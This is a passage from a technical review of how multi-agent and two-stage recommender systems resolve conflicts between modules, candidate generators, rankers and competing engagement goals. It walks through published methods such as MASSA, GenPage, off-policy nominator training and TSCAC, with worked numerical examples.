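| MASSA without signal entropy | MASAC plus signals | 0.440 | 0.055 | 0.495 |
| MASSA | adds entropy for the signals | 0.555 | 0.060 | 0.615 |

MASSA's lead is large, but this test cannot show that cooperation produced it. The clicks come from the old records, so a product counts as clicked whatever the other module shows, and replacing a repeated phone could not add a click. Each module's score depends only on its own order, so the best page combines the best order for each module taken separately.

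The differences must therefore reflect how well each method learned to rank. He and colleagues attribute DDPG's deficit against MADDPG to a lack of cooperation, but that deficit is 0.017, while moving from MADDPG to MASAC, which keeps the policies more varied, adds 0.148. COMA's last place is likewise weak evidence against shared rewards, because they have no externality to correct here. COM, which adapts the messages of Feng and colleagues to modules that act simultaneously, also did worse than MASSA. For the same reason, this doesn't show that messages are useless on a live page.

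Module 1 accounts for 0.188 of MASSA's 0.193 advantage over MASAC. It sits at the top of the page and received about six times as many clicks as module 2.

### A test with simulated customers

He et al. considered a live test too costly and risky, so they trained a neural network to simulate customers. It uses a customer's data and all six products on the page to predict the probability of a click on each product. A second phone on the page can lower the predicted probability of a click on the first, so the simulation is a better test of conflict. Each module could choose from 2,000 products instead of ten.

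MASSA again had the highest average total over ten runs. The version without signal entropy did better on module 2 but worse overall. He et al. interpret this as module 2 giving up a little of its own performance to improve the page's total. Given the training equations, a simpler explanation is that module 1 got better at attracting clicks and took some from module 2.

He and colleagues tested how the signal entropy term contributed to the gain by removing it and leaving the rest unchanged. Both versions levelled off during the first 20,000 training steps. The full version began to improve again at around 30,000 steps, and its ten runs ended close together. Without the term, improvement was slow and the runs ended further apart, which suggests that they had settled on different policies. The term evidently helped the search. They call the final policy globally optimal, but they do not know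 the best possible score in the simulator, so the curves show only that it was better than the policies learned without the term.

They also report that the simulator was over 90% accurate on test data and conclude that it can stand in for the real environment. That figure means little unless we know what share of products customers click. If customers clicked one product in twenty, a model that always predicted "no click" would be 95% accurate. The simulator was also trained on pages that the existing system built, so it may be wrong about the unfamiliar pages that a new policy would build. Training rewards the policy for exploiting any such errors that raise its score, and the same simulator is then used to evaluate the policy.

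Netflix faces this problem with a model that predicts the reward of a whole homepage. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls its page-level evaluation "largely circular" because the policy trains against the model that scores it. It adds a penalty that keeps new pages close to the ones Netflix already shows, where the predictions are most reliable. At Meta, *Learning Generative Ranking Policies for Whole-Page Optimization* (Qiu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) added an artificial benchmark for which the best page can be calculated exactly. Its method came closest to that page, so a scorer that overrates the method can't explain the result, though this holds only for artificial pages.

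The simulated results for MASSA are good evidence that varied signals help these policies learn. They don't show how many extra clicks the method would bring on Taobao, or whether it would reduce repetition, which He and colleagues did not measure in either test.

### One model for the page, or a plan for its modules

Later researchers used MASSA as a baseline for short video, but recent systems for whole pages often drop its main restriction, that modules cannot communicate. *GenPage* describes a single model that builds the Netflix homepage from top to bottom, so it can choose each row based on the rows above. The software prevents duplicates by blocking titles that the rules no longer allow. Modules that choose at the same time without communicating cannot apply such a rule.

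In a 14-day A/B test, the model raised Netflix's main engagement metric by 0.24%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17% to 0.30%, and cut the time needed to serve a page by 20%. This is stronger evidence than a simulator can give, but it is about the effect of replacing several stages with one model. The live version learned from rewards for individual titles and rows. Netflix has not yet run a live test of the version trained on whole-page reward.

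Modules still affect each other when duplicates are blocked. For example, a "Continue Watching" row near the top of the page leads many users to resume a familiar series instead of looking further down. To account for this, a model has to learn how each choice affects the rest of the page.

Qiu and colleagues train a model to raise the score of the whole page, regardless of which module receives the click. At each position, their method tries several candidates, uses the current model to fill the rest of the page after each one, and scores the complete pages. If π is a candidate's current probability and Q is its expected page score, its new probability is proportional to π × exp(Q/τ), so a smaller τ produces larger changes. Suppose the model has placed a phone and would next add a second phone with probability 0.6 or a case with probability 0.4. If the expected page scores are 0.35 with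 the second phone and 0.45 with the case, as in the earlier example, and τ is 0.1, the probability of the case rises to 0.64.

A page-level reward seems to work best alongside a reward for individual items. *PageLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with both, and its bad examples included deliberately repetitive lists. On Amazon toy data, removing the page-level reward lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 17.8%, and removing the item-level reward lowered it by 15.2%. The full system raised GMV by 0.44% in a week-long test with more than 10 million users of a shopping search engine. PageLLM ranks a single list, so it doesn't address how to divide a page among modules.

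The grocery platform Instacart keeps separate sections but plans them together. *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes the old storefront's lack of cohesion to merchandisers who created sections "in silos". In the new system, a language model first writes themes for the whole page, such as ingredients for weeknight meals, and a filter removes themes that are too similar. Other components then find and rank products for each theme. In a live test, customers added 2.7% more items to their carts per page view and 1.0% more per visit. The themes were also more personal than before, so the gain cannot be credited only to the filter. Because the filter compares themes rather than products, the same product can still appear under two different themes.

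Merging or planning a page takes more work than some operators want. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) uses a simpler learning method that only changes the order of a page's modules, on the grounds that full reinforcement learning is complex and needs a lot of data. Wilten (2025), in *Effective Diversification of Multi-Carousel Book Recommendation*, chooses a set of empty carousels (rows of books that users scroll sideways) and then fills each one separately. This keeps the system lightweight, but the choice of carousels cannot depend on whether two of them will show the same book.

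## Candidate generators that do not serve the ranker

Nominators resemble carousels that an operator fills separately, because each proposes items without information about the others' proposals. Unlike carousels, they affect the main objective only through the ranker, which selects the candidates users see.

Nominators are fast because they do much of their work in advance. In the common two-tower design, one neural network turns each item into a list of numbers and another does the same for the user. The platform can compute the item lists before anyone visits. The nominator then scores an item by taking the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. The ranker usually processes user and item features together, which is more accurate but requires a separate calculation for every candidate (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021, *On component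 interactions in two-stage recommender systems*). Each nominator may choose only from its own part of the catalogue, called its *pool*.

### A better nominator and a worse list

In this invented example, a video service shows two videos per visit and wants viewers to finish them. Nominator B always proposes a quiz, which viewers finish with probability 0.30, and a recipe, which they finish with probability 0.28. Nominator A also proposes two videos, and its team tests it by the average probability that viewers finish them. The ranker shows the two candidates it estimates viewers are most likely to finish. Its estimates are correct except for a trailer, which it puts at 0.50 when the true probability is 0.20.

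| A proposes | A's own test | Ranker shows | Videos finished per visit (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| concert (0.40), lecture (0.10) | 0.25 | concert, quiz | 0.70 |
| concert (0.40), trailer (0.20) | 0.30 | trailer, concert | 0.60 |
| quiz (0.30), recipe (0.28) | 0.29 | quiz, recipe | 0.58 |

The lecture lowers A's test score but does not lower G, because the ranker leaves it out. If A replaces the lecture with the trailer, its score rises to 0.30. The ranker then shows the trailer instead of the quiz, and G falls by 0.10. If A instead proposes the quiz and the recipe, its score also rises, but B already supplies both videos and no generator proposes the concert any more. G falls to 0.58 even though the ranker scores all the candidates correctly.

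Both are cross-purpose changes. The operator can undo the damage from the trailer by correcting the ranker's estimate or by training A to leave out videos that the ranker overrates, but no improvement to the ranker can restore the concert.

A safer test would estimate how a new nominator changes what users finally see. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) does this with logs from the existing system. The logs must come from a version that makes some choices at random. If the ranker would show an item twice as often with the new nominator as it did in the log, each logged result for that item counts double.

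The log has no results for items that only the new nominator proposes. The standard estimate counts their reward as zero, so it undervalues a nominator that finds good new items. Wang and colleagues try two corrections. One shifts the weight of the new items to items that both nominators propose, and the other uses similar old items as stand-ins. They also train a model to predict the rewards that the log lacks. On synthetic and benchmark data, their estimates were less biased than estimates that ignored the change in candidates. The corrections depend on new items resembling old ones, but a nominator built to find unusual items will often propose items that don't.

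### Regret in two stages

To compare whole systems, Hron and colleagues use *regret*, the total reward that a system gives up by not always showing the best item. If the best item on visit t would earn r\*ₜ and the item shown earns rₜ, the regret after T visits is

R = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

A system that learns well makes fewer mistakes as it collects data, so its regret grows more and more slowly. If it keeps making the same mistake, it loses about the same amount on every visit, and its regret grows linearly with the number of visits, as it would if the system picked items at random.

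In a two-stage system, each visit's regret has two parts. If r̃ₜ is the reward of the best candidate that any nominator proposed, then

r\*ₜ − rₜ = (r\*ₜ − r̃ₜ) + (r̃ₜ − rₜ),

where r\*ₜ − r̃ₜ is the nominators' regret and r̃ₜ − rₜ is the ranker's. If the video service had room for only one video, losing the concert would cost 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, all of it nominator regret. Showing the trailer instead of the concert would cost 0.20, all of it ranker regret, although a change to nominator A brought the trailer in. The split therefore locates a loss without settling which team should act.

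Hron and colleagues measured regret in simulations with linear models, which predict an item's reward as a weighted sum of its features. The ranker used all the features, and each nominator used a random subset. With artificial data, the systems chose among 10 to 10,000 items for 1,000 rounds. Other simulations used real data from AmazonCat-13K, a collection of Amazon reviews labelled with product categories. In these, the ranker had 400 features, each nominator had between 5 and 400, and a run lasted 5,000 rounds. About 11% of the possible choices earned a reward.

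Two-stage systems had much less regret than single-stage systems limited to the nominators' features, because the ranker could use its extra features to choose among the candidates. On the Amazon data, the nominators accounted for most of the regret when there were few of them, and the ranker did when there were many. Chance explains part of this shift. If one item in ten is a good choice, two nominators that each pick one item at random from separate pools will include a good item on 19% of visits, ten nominators on 65%, and twenty on 88%.

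Random candidates would work less well in real catalogues. If one video in 100,000 suits a viewer, 500 random candidates will include such a video on only about 0.5% of visits. The simulations also did not compare separate training with joint training. They are good evidence that the score of each component in isolation does not predict how well the system performs, but the argument against separate training depends on a proof.

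### Why more data may not help a nominator

The ranker can safely train alone if its learning method keeps regret below some bound whatever candidates it receives. Hron and colleagues show that the same bound then holds for the ranker's part of the regret in a two-stage system. Nominators have no such guarantee. They receive feedback only on items that the ranker shows, and their engineers must decide whether to train each nominator on all of that feedback, including results for items outside its pool, or only on results for items in its pool.

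Hron and colleagues prove that either choice can produce regret that grows linearly, however much data the nominator receives. The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are a linear function of the full set of features. Each nominator has only some of those features and fits a linear model by ridge regression, which minimises squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The proof also assumes that, on a share of visits that does not shrink to zero, a nominator proposes the item it predicts to be best.

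One of the paper's examples has three items. Nominator 1 has only item 1 in its pool, so it always proposes that item. Nominator 2 has items 2 and 3 and represents each with two numbers.

| Item | True mean reward | Features available to nominator 2 | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on its own items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | (0, −1) | −0.375 | not in its pool |
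| 2 | 0.50 | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | (0, 1) | 0.375 | 1.00 |

The prediction for item 3 is the weight on the second feature, and the prediction for item 1 is the same weight with its sign reversed. A weight of 1 would fit item 3, and a weight of −0.25 would fit item 1. Least squares gives the midpoint, 0.375. Nominator 2 then proposes item 2, so even a perfect ranker can earn at most 0.50, although the best item would earn 1. Including item 1 in the training data distorts the estimate for item 3, even though nominator 2 can never propose item 1. More data would only bring the estimated weight closer to 0.375. Training nominator 2 only on its own items would give the correct answer.

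With four items, the opposite can happen. Their mean rewards are 0.75, 1, 0.167 and 0.875, and nominator 2 has every item except item 1. Items 2 and 4 now need opposite weights. If nominator 2 trains only on its own items, it proposes item 3, the worst. Item 1 has the same features as item 2, so also training on item 1's results moves the weight far enough for nominator 2 to propose item 2, the best. Each training rule therefore fails for some divisions of the catalogue.

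These examples assume that the nominator eventually receives results for every item, but a live system learns only from what it shows. Hron and colleagues argue by contradiction that the average loss of such a system can also fail to shrink to zero. They construct four equally likely situations, each with a different item that is the only one worth showing. If the average loss did shrink to zero, the system would almost always show the right item, and its data would lead nominator 2 to one particular set of weights. But those weights predict a negative reward for one of the four items, so nominator 2 would keep failing to nominate that item when it was the right one to show, which would keep the average loss above zero.

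Hron and colleagues describe the outcome as on par with random recommendation. The proof supports this for the growth of regret, which is linear in both cases, but the amount of regret can differ. In the example with three items, a random choice would earn 0.583 on average, more than the system's 0.50. In the example with four, a random choice would earn 0.698, less than the 0.75 that a perfect ranker would get by showing item 1. The proof also doesn't show how often real systems fail this way. Hron and colleagues call their pools "essentially adversarial", and in the live version, adding a nominator for the missing item alone removes the linear regret.

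### A well-trained ranker that blocks exploration

Recommenders must sometimes try items whose value is uncertain, which researchers call *exploration*. LinUCB, a widely used rule, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's estimated reward and picks the item with the highest total. An untried item gets a large bonus, which shrinks as results come in. The rule is close to optimal for a system with one stage. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can produce linear regret when a ranker and its nominators apply it separately.

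Their example has items P, Q and R, with expected rewards of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. One nominator always proposes P, and the other chooses between Q and R. The ranker has already learned the three values from earlier data, but the nominators start with no data.

1. The second nominator has never received a result for Q, so Q's bonus is large and the nominator proposes it.
2. The ranker compares Q with P and correctly shows P.
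3. The second nominator again receives no result for Q. The bonus stays large, and on the next visit it usually proposes Q again.

The system keeps showing P when it could show R, and loses 0.25 each time. A single-stage system would show Q a few times, learn that it is poor and stop showing it. Here the ranker is accurate enough to avoid Q, so the nominator never gets the trials it needs to learn that Q is poor. In 400 simulated runs, the separate rules did worse the more data the ranker started with, and the effect remained large when the ranker's initial estimates contained errors.

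The remedy is to synchronise the two stages. After each visit, if the nominator is more uncertain than the ranker about the item it proposed, it adopts the ranker's estimate and uncertainty for that item and changes the rest of its model as little as possible. In the example, the nominator learns Q's value without any user seeing Q, and can then propose R. The method uses quantities that LinUCB already computes. With synchronisation, a better-trained ranker reduced regret in the simulations.

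This evidence comes from three items, and both stages used the same features. When nominators have fewer features, a correction for one item also changes the predictions for others. A nominator would also copy the ranker's confident mistakes. If the ranker had wrongly put R at 0.25, synchronisation could stop the nominator from proposing the best item.

### Giving nominators separate pools

Separate pools prevent nominators from duplicating each other's proposals, as A and B did when both proposed the quiz, and let each nominator fit its limited model to fewer items. But a bad division can do harm, as the failed examples show, and a large catalogue has too many possible divisions to check by hand. Hron and colleagues (2021) therefore learn the division with a *mixture of experts*, a model in which a gate decides how much each nominator's prediction counts for each item.

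The nominators and the gate train together. If one nominator predicts the rewards of cookery videos more accurately than the others, the gate gives it more weight for those videos, and the results of those videos then have more influence on that nominator's training. The nominators gradually specialise. The operator can turn the weights into fixed pools and remove the gate, so the rest of the system need not change.

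Hron and colleagues compared learned pools with random ones for 10 and 20 nominators on the Amazon data, with 100 items and 50,000 test cases. Learned pools improved precision and recall among the top five items in most configurations. They tended to do worse with only 100 training examples per item or with very detailed item descriptions, probably because the model overfit the training data. The researchers did not test learned pools on a live platform. The training objective contains no term for the ranker, so it does not train a nominator to leave out items that the ranker overrates.

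### Training nominators on what the ranker would show

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2020) include the ranker in *Off-policy Learning in Two-stage Recommender Systems*. For a user in state s, let p(C | s) be the probability that the nominator produces the candidate set C, and q(a | C, s) the probability that the ranker then shows item a. The whole system shows a with probability

π(a | s) = Σ p(C | s) q(a | C, s),

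where the sum runs over all candidate sets. Training uses a log from an older system that showed a with probability π₀(a | s). It multiplies each logged reward by π/π₀ and adjusts the nominator to raise the average. If the old system showed a video on 10% of visits and the new one would show it on 30%, a logged reward for that video counts three times.

Proposing an item that the ranker never shows cannot raise this average, and proposing an item that the ranker overrates can lower it. If the video service could show only one video, the ranker would pick the concert from a set without the trailer, but the trailer from a set with both. A reward for the concert therefore favours sets without the trailer, and the nominator can learn to leave the trailer out.

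Ma and colleagues report that the method improved the whole system on datasets with large catalogues, compared with training that ignored the ranker. Recohut's *Off-Policy Learning in Two-stage Recommender Systems*, a page with code for the method, describes a test on film ratings with simulated viewer responses. Like MASSA's test with simulated customers, this test cannot measure an effect on real users.

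The method becomes unstable when the nominator proposes many items, as Kiyohara, Curmei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credit-assigned Policy Gradient for Early Stage Retrieval in Two-stage Ranking*. When a candidate set leads to a reward, training makes the whole set more likely, including candidates that users never saw. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 items from 1,000, so the data cover only a tiny fraction of them and the updates vary widely. Their method instead raises the probability that the rewarded item is among the candidates, whichever others are chosen.

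They compared the new method with a simplified form of the older one on KuaiRec, a dataset with the responses of 1,411 users to 3,326 videos. With 200 candidates, the new method's average reward was 7.10 against 5.92 after 50,000 training steps, and 8.32 against 8.26 after 500,000. With 50 candidates, it led early, by 5.61 to 5.05, but finished behind, at 7.19 against 7.91. Its main advantage is therefore that it learns faster when there are many candidates. This matters on a live platform, where users see poor recommendations while the model is still learning.

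The simplification can bring back the problem of overrated items. The new method in effect values an item by its reward multiplied by the chance that the ranker shows it once nominated. If the ranker always shows the trailer but shows the quiz only half the time, the trailer is worth 0.20 and the quiz 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, so training favours the trailer despite its lower reward. Kiyohara and colleagues rule this out by assuming a reasonably accurate ranker, one that may favour a worse item only by a smaller factor than the better item's advantage in reward. Here the ranker favours the trailer by a factor of 2, while the quiz's reward is only 1.5 times the trailer's, so the condition fails. They also assume that one item's reward does not depend on the others shown, which excludes the effects of repetition.

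### Training every stage together

Both methods leave the ranker fixed. When the nominator changes, the ranker receives candidates unlike those it was trained on, so its estimates may become less accurate. An operator can avoid this problem by training the stages together, much as the shared critic on Taobao linked two search engines.

In *Towards Two-Stage Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Liao and de Rijke (2025) trained the nominator and ranker jointly. On each small batch of logged clicks, they updated the nominator and then the ranker, both to increase expected clicks on the final list. They measured ranking quality on a scale where 1 is perfect and the top places count most. With a million logged interactions and 500 candidates, joint training scored 0.504 and separate training 0.489. Across nine combinations of log size and candidate count, joint training scored 0.008 to 0.017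 higher. The data were partly synthetic, and both stages used the same kind of model. A real nominator is usually much simpler than its ranker, so the test leaves out one of the main causes of conflict between the stages.

*Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network*, from Kuaishou, trains both stages to minimize a common loss function. The loss treats p₁p₂ as an item's chance of reaching the user, where p₁ is the probability that the nominator keeps the item and p₂ is the probability that the ranker selects it. For an item that should reach the user, the loss is −ln(p₁p₂) = −ln p₁ − ln p₂, so each stage learns to keep the item regardless of the other stage's estimate.

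For an item that should not reach the user, the loss is −ln(1 − p₁p₂), so the nominator's training depends on the ranker's probability, p₂. The gradient of the loss with respect to p₁ is p₂/(1 − p₁p₂). When p₁ is 0.5, this gradient is 1.64 if the ranker would select the item with probability 0.9, but only 0.11 if that probability is 0.1. The nominator therefore learns mainly to remove items that the ranker overrates, rather than those the ranker would reject anyway. A further loss trains each stage separately, because the shared loss gives weak guidance when the estimated probabilities are close to zero.

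The offline test used 40 items per case from a real cascade. The nominator kept 30, and the ranker chose 20 of those. The measure was *recall*, the share of the ten correct items that remained.

| Training method | Nominator alone | Ranker alone, on all 40 items | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| each stage separately | 0.9706 | 0.8410 | 0.8539 |
| both stages on items from the whole cascade | 0.9691 | 0.8660 | 0.8666 |
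| common loss plus separate losses | 0.9700 | 0.8729 | 0.8732 |

Separate training produced the nominator with the highest recall, but the lowest recall for the two stages together. This resembles the invented example, but the rankers also differ, and that difference probably explains most of the result. In the last two rows, the ranker does almost as well on all 40 items as on the nominator's 30, so the nominator adds little. The method in the middle row, which has no common loss, achieved 0.0127 of the total improvement of 0.0193. Removing the common loss from the full method lowered recall by only 0.0022.

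The live test, on an advertising system, is more persuasive. The method raised revenue by 4.10% and conversions, the actions advertisers want from users, by 1.60%. The control already trained its stages on items from the whole cascade, so the gain cannot come simply from giving the ranker a wider range of examples. This advertising result does not show how the same training would affect watch time.

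Joint training has drawbacks. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* states that RankFlow, an earlier method that updates the stages in turn, can make training more complex and less stable. When engineers tested the paper's own loss offline, they trained each stage as if it selected ten items, instead of the actual 30 and 20, because larger numbers tend to produce conflicting updates. The teams also lose some independence. A nominator may learn to leave out good videos that the current ranker underrates. If the ranker's team later corrects those scores, viewers still won't see the videos until the nominator's team retrains its model.

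## Likes, follows and comments against watch time in short video

Conflicts can also arise inside the ranker. In a short-video app, several agents can score the same videos, each for a different viewer response. Every view has a watch time, and a few views also lead to a like, a follow, a comment or a share. An agent trained on likes may favour a song that many people like within ten seconds, while one trained on watch time may favour a film recap that they watch for a minute.

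Engineers at Kuaishou treat total watch time as the main objective and interactions such as likes, follows and comments as auxiliary goals. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) gives a commercial reason for this priority. Apps compete for a user's limited attention, but a user who shares videos on one app can also share them on another, so a platform can accept a small loss of shares.

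Two methods start from this division but use the interactions differently. To protect the interactions, Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic (TSCAC) first learns a policy for each kind and then trains a watch-time policy that must stay close to those policies. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes the method most fully. The Model-based Multi-agent Ranking Framework (MMRF, 2024) instead has auxiliary agents that score the videos for likes, follows and comments, and a main agent that uses their information to increase watch time.

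### Rare likes and constant watch time

The simplest method would be to reward watch time plus λ times the number of interactions, but interactions are rare. In KuaiRand, a public dataset with 68 million records from a short-video app, 1.61% of records include a like and 0.24% a comment.

Suppose that watch time typically varies by 20 seconds from one video to the next and that a like counts as much as 5 seconds. If likes and watch time are unrelated, likes account for about 0.1% of the variance in the reward. A critic trained on the sum can predict it almost perfectly even if it can barely predict likes. A larger λ would give likes more influence, but the critic would then have to learn from rare, large rewards.

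A single critic also has to use a single discount factor γ. Cai, Zhan and colleagues found that, in live use, 0.95 worked best for watch time and 0 for interactions. The watch-time policy is therefore optimized for viewing later in the session as well as for the current video, while the interaction policy is optimized only for the response to the current video.

TSCAC gives each response its own critic. In a comparison using one day of data and the same γ, the sum of two separate critics correlated slightly better with the observed totals than one joint critic, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. Cai and colleagues regard a difference of 0.1% as significant, but the larger differences between the methods come from how they train the policy.

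### How TSCAC keeps watch time close to the other goals

The operator's problem is to choose a policy π that maximises expected watch time V₁ while keeping every other response above a minimum:

maximise V₁(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ Cᵢ for i = 2, …, m.

TSCAC replaces this with a problem that is easier to solve, in two stages.

1. For each auxiliary response i, it trains a critic Vᵢ and a policy πᵢ. After each step it computes the *advantage*, Aᵢ = rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than the critic expected, and the policy then makes that action more likely.
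2. It trains the watch-time policy to maximise its own advantage, A₁, with a limit on how far it may move from each πᵢ. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(π‖πᵢ) = Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/πᵢ(a|s)]. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows when π often picks videos that πᵢ rarely picks.

Each limit receives a multiplier λᵢ, in effect a price for moving away from πᵢ. Training then maximises expected A₁ minus the sum of λᵢD(π‖πᵢ). Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution. With Λ for the sum of the multipliers,

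π\*(a|s) ∝ π₂(a|s)^(λ₂/Λ) × … × πₘ(a|s)^(λₘ/Λ) × exp(A₁/Λ).

The auxiliary policies give each video a starting probability, and the last factor raises it for videos that users watch longer than expected. A neural network then learns to imitate π\*.

Suppose the only auxiliary policy, for likes, picks a song with probability 0.8 and a film recap with probability 0.2. The watch-time advantage is −1 for the song and +1 for the recap. With λ = 1, the main policy shows the recap with probability 0.65. This probability falls to 0.27 with λ = 5, close to the likes policy's 0.2, and rises to 0.93 with λ = 0.5.

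With several auxiliary policies and equal multipliers, the starting probability is proportional to the geometric mean of the policies' probabilities, so a very low probability from one policy can nearly exclude a video. If the likes policy gives the recap 0.5 and the comments policy gives it 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.022, although the ordinary average is 0.25. Only a large watch-time advantage can make up for such a low starting probability.

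Closeness to a likes policy is also an imperfect measure of how many likes a policy collects. Suppose two songs earn equally many likes, and the likes policy has settled on the first. If users watch the second for longer, switching to it would raise watch time without losing likes, but the formula still penalises the switch. Conversely, a policy can be close to πᵢ and still fall below the minimum Cᵢ. Cai, Zhan and colleagues note that the right constraint level is hard to specify in practice, so they fix the multiplier instead. The later version uses the same λ for every response. Fixing the multiplier sets the strength of the penalty but does not guarantee a particular number of likes.

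### Scoring a new policy on old views

Both methods had offline tests, which score a new policy on views that an older system produced. Two measures appear in them.

*GAUC*, or group area under the curve, measures how well a model orders each user's videos. For a yes-or-no response such as a like, a user's AUC is the probability that a video she liked has a higher score than one she did not. If she liked one of five videos and the model gave it the second-highest score, it scores higher than three of the other four, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average. GAUC averages the AUC over users, usually with more weight for those who saw more videos, and does not compare one user's videos with another's.

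*NCIS*, or normalised capped importance sampling, estimates how much reward a new policy would earn. It multiplies each logged reward by π/π₀, as the training of nominators on logged data did, but caps this weight:

w = min{c, π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)},

where π₀ is the logged policy and c the cap. The score is Σwr/Σw, the weighted average of the logged rewards. Take three views that lasted 10, 20 and 60 seconds, and suppose the new policy would show those videos 0.5, 1 and 6 times as often as the old one. With a cap of 3, the score is (5 + 20 + 180)/4.5 = 45.6 seconds, against a plain average of 30. Without the cap it would be 51.3. The cap keeps a few unusual views from dominating the estimate, at the price of some bias.

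If a policy exactly imitates the log, normalized capped importance sampling (NCIS) gives every view a weight of 1, and the policy's score equals the logged average. This makes imitation a useful baseline, because a method that scores lower appears to be worse than the system that produced the data. But NCIS corrects only for the current choice. If the new policy had shown different videos earlier in the session, the user might have reached this point in a different mood or might have left before reaching it.

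### TSCAC on logged data

Cai and colleagues tested TSCAC on the 150 most-viewed videos in KuaiRand. The table gives the change in NCIS score relative to imitation. "Dislikes" are the app's explicit negative reports, so a lower number is better.

| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| combined reward, one critic (RCPO) | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| combined reward, separate critics | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
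| Pareto method | −7.4% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% |
| TSCAC | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

Reward-constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) is an earlier method for learning under constraints. Giving it separate critics sharply reduced dislikes but lowered its other gains. TSCAC did better than both versions of RCPO on every measure in the table, which suggests that the second stage matters more than the separate critics.

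The Pareto-optimal policy found by the Pareto method had very few dislikes but 7.4% less watch time. Pareto optimality does not give watch time priority, so such a policy can be a poor one for the operator. The dislike figures are based on little data, because dislikes occur in only 0.048% of records.

The engineers also varied λ, which sets the strength of the constraint protecting interactions, from 0.00001 to 0.1. On these data, watch time fell as λ rose. Interactions were highest at 0.0001. A weaker constraint gives them little protection, while Cai and colleagues say only that too strong a constraint affects learning. Because the constraint uses a geometric mean, interactions may also fall at higher λ because a policy that must stay close to four others at once cannot follow any of them fully.

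The size of TSCAC's advantage over imitation depends on the measure. Cai and colleagues also used discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to responses to videos ranked near the top. On that measure, TSCAC's gain in watch time fell from 2.23% to 0.39%, and its gain in likes fell from 18.80% to 1.88%. DeepFM, an ordinary supervised model, gained 0.41% in watch time.

The penalty does not always reduce performance on the main goal. In a test on 257,932 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, the main goal was the overall rating, and seven ratings, such as those for service and location, were auxiliary. TSCAC and the combined reward with separate critics both scored 3.99 overall, against 3.92 for imitation. For location, TSCAC scored 2.98, imitation 2.93 and the combined method 2.87.

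### TSCAC with real users

In the live test, the policy's action was a list of numbers describing what the user would probably enjoy. The system took the dot product of this list with each candidate video's list and showed the video with the highest score. The auxiliary reward recorded whether the user shared, downloaded or commented on the video. Engineers trained the models for a few days, froze them and compared them within one day. The figures are changes relative to the platform's supervised ranking model.

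| Measure | Combined reward | Interactions only | TSCAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.309% | +0.117% | +0.379% |
| Shares | −0.707% | +5.008% | +3.376% |
| Downloads | +0.153% | +1.952% | +1.733% |
| Comments | −1.313% | −0.101% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues treat a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions as significant. By that standard, TSCAC's watch-time lead of 0.07 points over the combined reward is too small to count, but its lead of about 4 points in shares is clearly significant.

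The middle column of figures is the most relevant to the conflict. A policy trained only on interactions raised both shares and watch time compared with the platform's existing model, with watch time up 0.117%, probably because people also keep watching the kind of video that they share. But switching from TSCAC to the interaction policy would raise shares by 1.6 points and lower watch time by 0.26 points. A weak ranker can therefore improve on both goals, but once it is strong, it has to give up some of one to improve the other.

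The test did not include a policy trained on watch time alone, so it cannot show how much the constraint reduced watch time, or whether staying close to the interaction policy helped the main policy learn. Cai and colleagues report that shares and comments rose first in training and that watch time then increased while interactions fell slightly, which is consistent with either possibility.

Comments fell under all three policies. Cai and colleagues see a natural trade-off between comments and watch time. The reward may also have contributed, because it counted shares, downloads and comments all as interactions, so a policy could raise the total through shares while losing comments. Protecting comments would have required a separate auxiliary policy for them, as in the offline test.

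In the 2022 version of the work, 80% of users kept the supervised model and each of four test policies got 5%. That version also includes a combined method with separate critics, which raised watch time by 0.283% and lowered shares by 1.075%, no better overall than one critic. This supports the impression from the offline results that the closeness penalty accounts for most of the benefit. The 2022 and 2023 tables agree to three decimals on the combined reward and the interaction policy, but TSCAC's gain in watch time is 0.336% in one and 0.379% in the other. The 2023 table may therefore combine results from different tests, which is another reason not to rely on the 0.07-point lead.

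### How MMRF uses auxiliary agents

TSCAC finishes training its auxiliary policies before it starts optimizing watch time, whereas MMRF trains its agents together. As Ranganathan and colleagues describe MMRF, the main agent optimizes watch time, and an "Attentive Collaboration Mechanism" determines how much the main agent draws on each auxiliary agent.

*Attention* is a way for a neural network to weight several inputs according to the situation. In its standard form, the main agent computes a list of numbers q, the query, from the current user and videos. Each auxiliary agent j supplies two lists, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The value carries the information and the key determines how relevant it is:

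wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kₗ), with the sum over all auxiliary agents l.

The main agent then receives the weighted sum Σwⱼvⱼ. If the products q·kⱼ are 2 for likes, 1 for follows and 0 for comments, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training can produce quite different weights for a user who rarely likes anything but often comments.

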